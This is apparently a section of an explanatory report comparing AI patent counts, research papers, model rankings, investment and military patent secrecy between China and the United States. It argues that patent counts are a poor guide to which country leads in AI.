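A company has to reveal a training method to patent it, but if it keeps the method secret, competitors may never learn how it works. Secrecy is especially attractive for methods that run only on a company's own servers, because the company would struggle to prove that a competitor was using the same method. AI also changes so quickly that a method may be out of date by the time an examiner grants the patent.

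According to WIPO, OpenAI's 35 patent filings cover product features, such as code generation and text editing, and not the basic design of its models. Anthropic and DeepSeek are not among WIPO's 25 largest owners of generative AI patents. The company ranked 25th had 349 patent families by the end of 2025, so Anthropic and DeepSeek each had at most that many.

Even a company with many patents may keep its most important work secret. Alphabet is the largest American owner of generative AI patents, but Google is among the developers that no longer disclose details such as the size of their training data, according to the AI Index.

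Companies and universities also publish inventions without patenting them. Publication generally prevents a later patent in China, while American law gives inventors a year after publishing to file. Papers written entirely within industry made up 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those from 2024, even though industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025. Counting papers as well as patents would probably still miss much of the work at leading companies.

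Patent counts also leave out work that companies release openly, unless they file patents on it too. For example, DeepSeek lets other developers download its models, and Huawei has contributed code to vLLM, free software for running language models (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

The leader changes with the measure, even when most of the figures come from the same AI Index:

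| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 97,990 | 15,920 |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 35 | 59 |
| Stars for AI projects on GitHub, to 2025 | 9.0 million | 30.0 million |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion |

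China's patent lead is much smaller per person, and South Korea is ahead of both countries with 14.3 patents per 100,000 people. The shares of papers are rough because they cover only English-language papers, and the authors' country is unknown for 39% of those. Stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, are users' bookmarks, so they measure popularity. The counts of notable models have also changed. News reports in April gave 30 for China and 50 for the United States.

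### Do the top patent owners have the best models?

The ranking of patent owners looks very different from the ranking of models. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind.

| Developer | Generative AI patents, to late 2025 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 families | Sarashina, a Japanese-language model |
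| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 families | Gemini, among the strongest in late 2026 |
| ByteDance | 789 families | Dola-Seed 2.0, the top Chinese model in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | At most 349 families | Claude, the top model in March 2026 and among the strongest in late 2026 |
| DeepSeek | At most 349 families | R1, which briefly matched the top American model in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | 35 filings | GPT, among the strongest in late 2026 |

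SoftBank has about 85 times as many patent families as OpenAI has filings, yet it is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Google has both patents and good models, but a company can have either without the other.

The March 2026 ranking comes from Arena, where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points, or 2.7%. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Arena's scores follow a system like the one used to rate chess players, in which the expected share of wins is:

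share of wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead in points ÷ 400))

A 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. In May 2023, the lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to at least 85%. China had almost caught up by this measure in March 2026, but people's preferences in short conversations do not measure how well a model handles long or difficult tasks.

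China already had a large lead in AI patents in 2023, when its models were far behind those of the United States. Its models then improved much faster than the patent ratio changed, so patent counts would have been a poor way to track the competition between the two countries.

Computing power probably explains more of the remaining gap. On December 6, 2026, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave the company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint on building it. Chi and Xu report that MiniMax responded with a redesign that includes a method using only about 0.2% of the data in its calculations. Yan said M4 was 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. Shortages can therefore lead to inventions that a company with more chips may have less need for.

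### Military AI

Public patent data leave out some military inventions in both countries. China has a separate system for national defense patents, which stay secret unless the government declassifies them. In the United States, the USPTO can issue a secrecy order if publishing an application would harm national security. While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants a patent. Public counts therefore can't show how many of these inventions involve AI, or which country has more.

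Searching the public patents for military terms could miss inventions with military uses, because a patent need not mention them. The Shenzhen firm's crack detector could inspect batteries for electric cars or for military drones, and its patent could read the same either way. Counting patents owned by military universities and arms manufacturers would find some relevant inventions, but would also include their civilian work and miss patents from civilian companies that supply the armed forces. Neither method shows whether an army has bought or used an invention.

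Official assessments can draw on evidence other than patent counts. The House Homeland Security Committee report has one annex on the Chinese developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and another that is classified.
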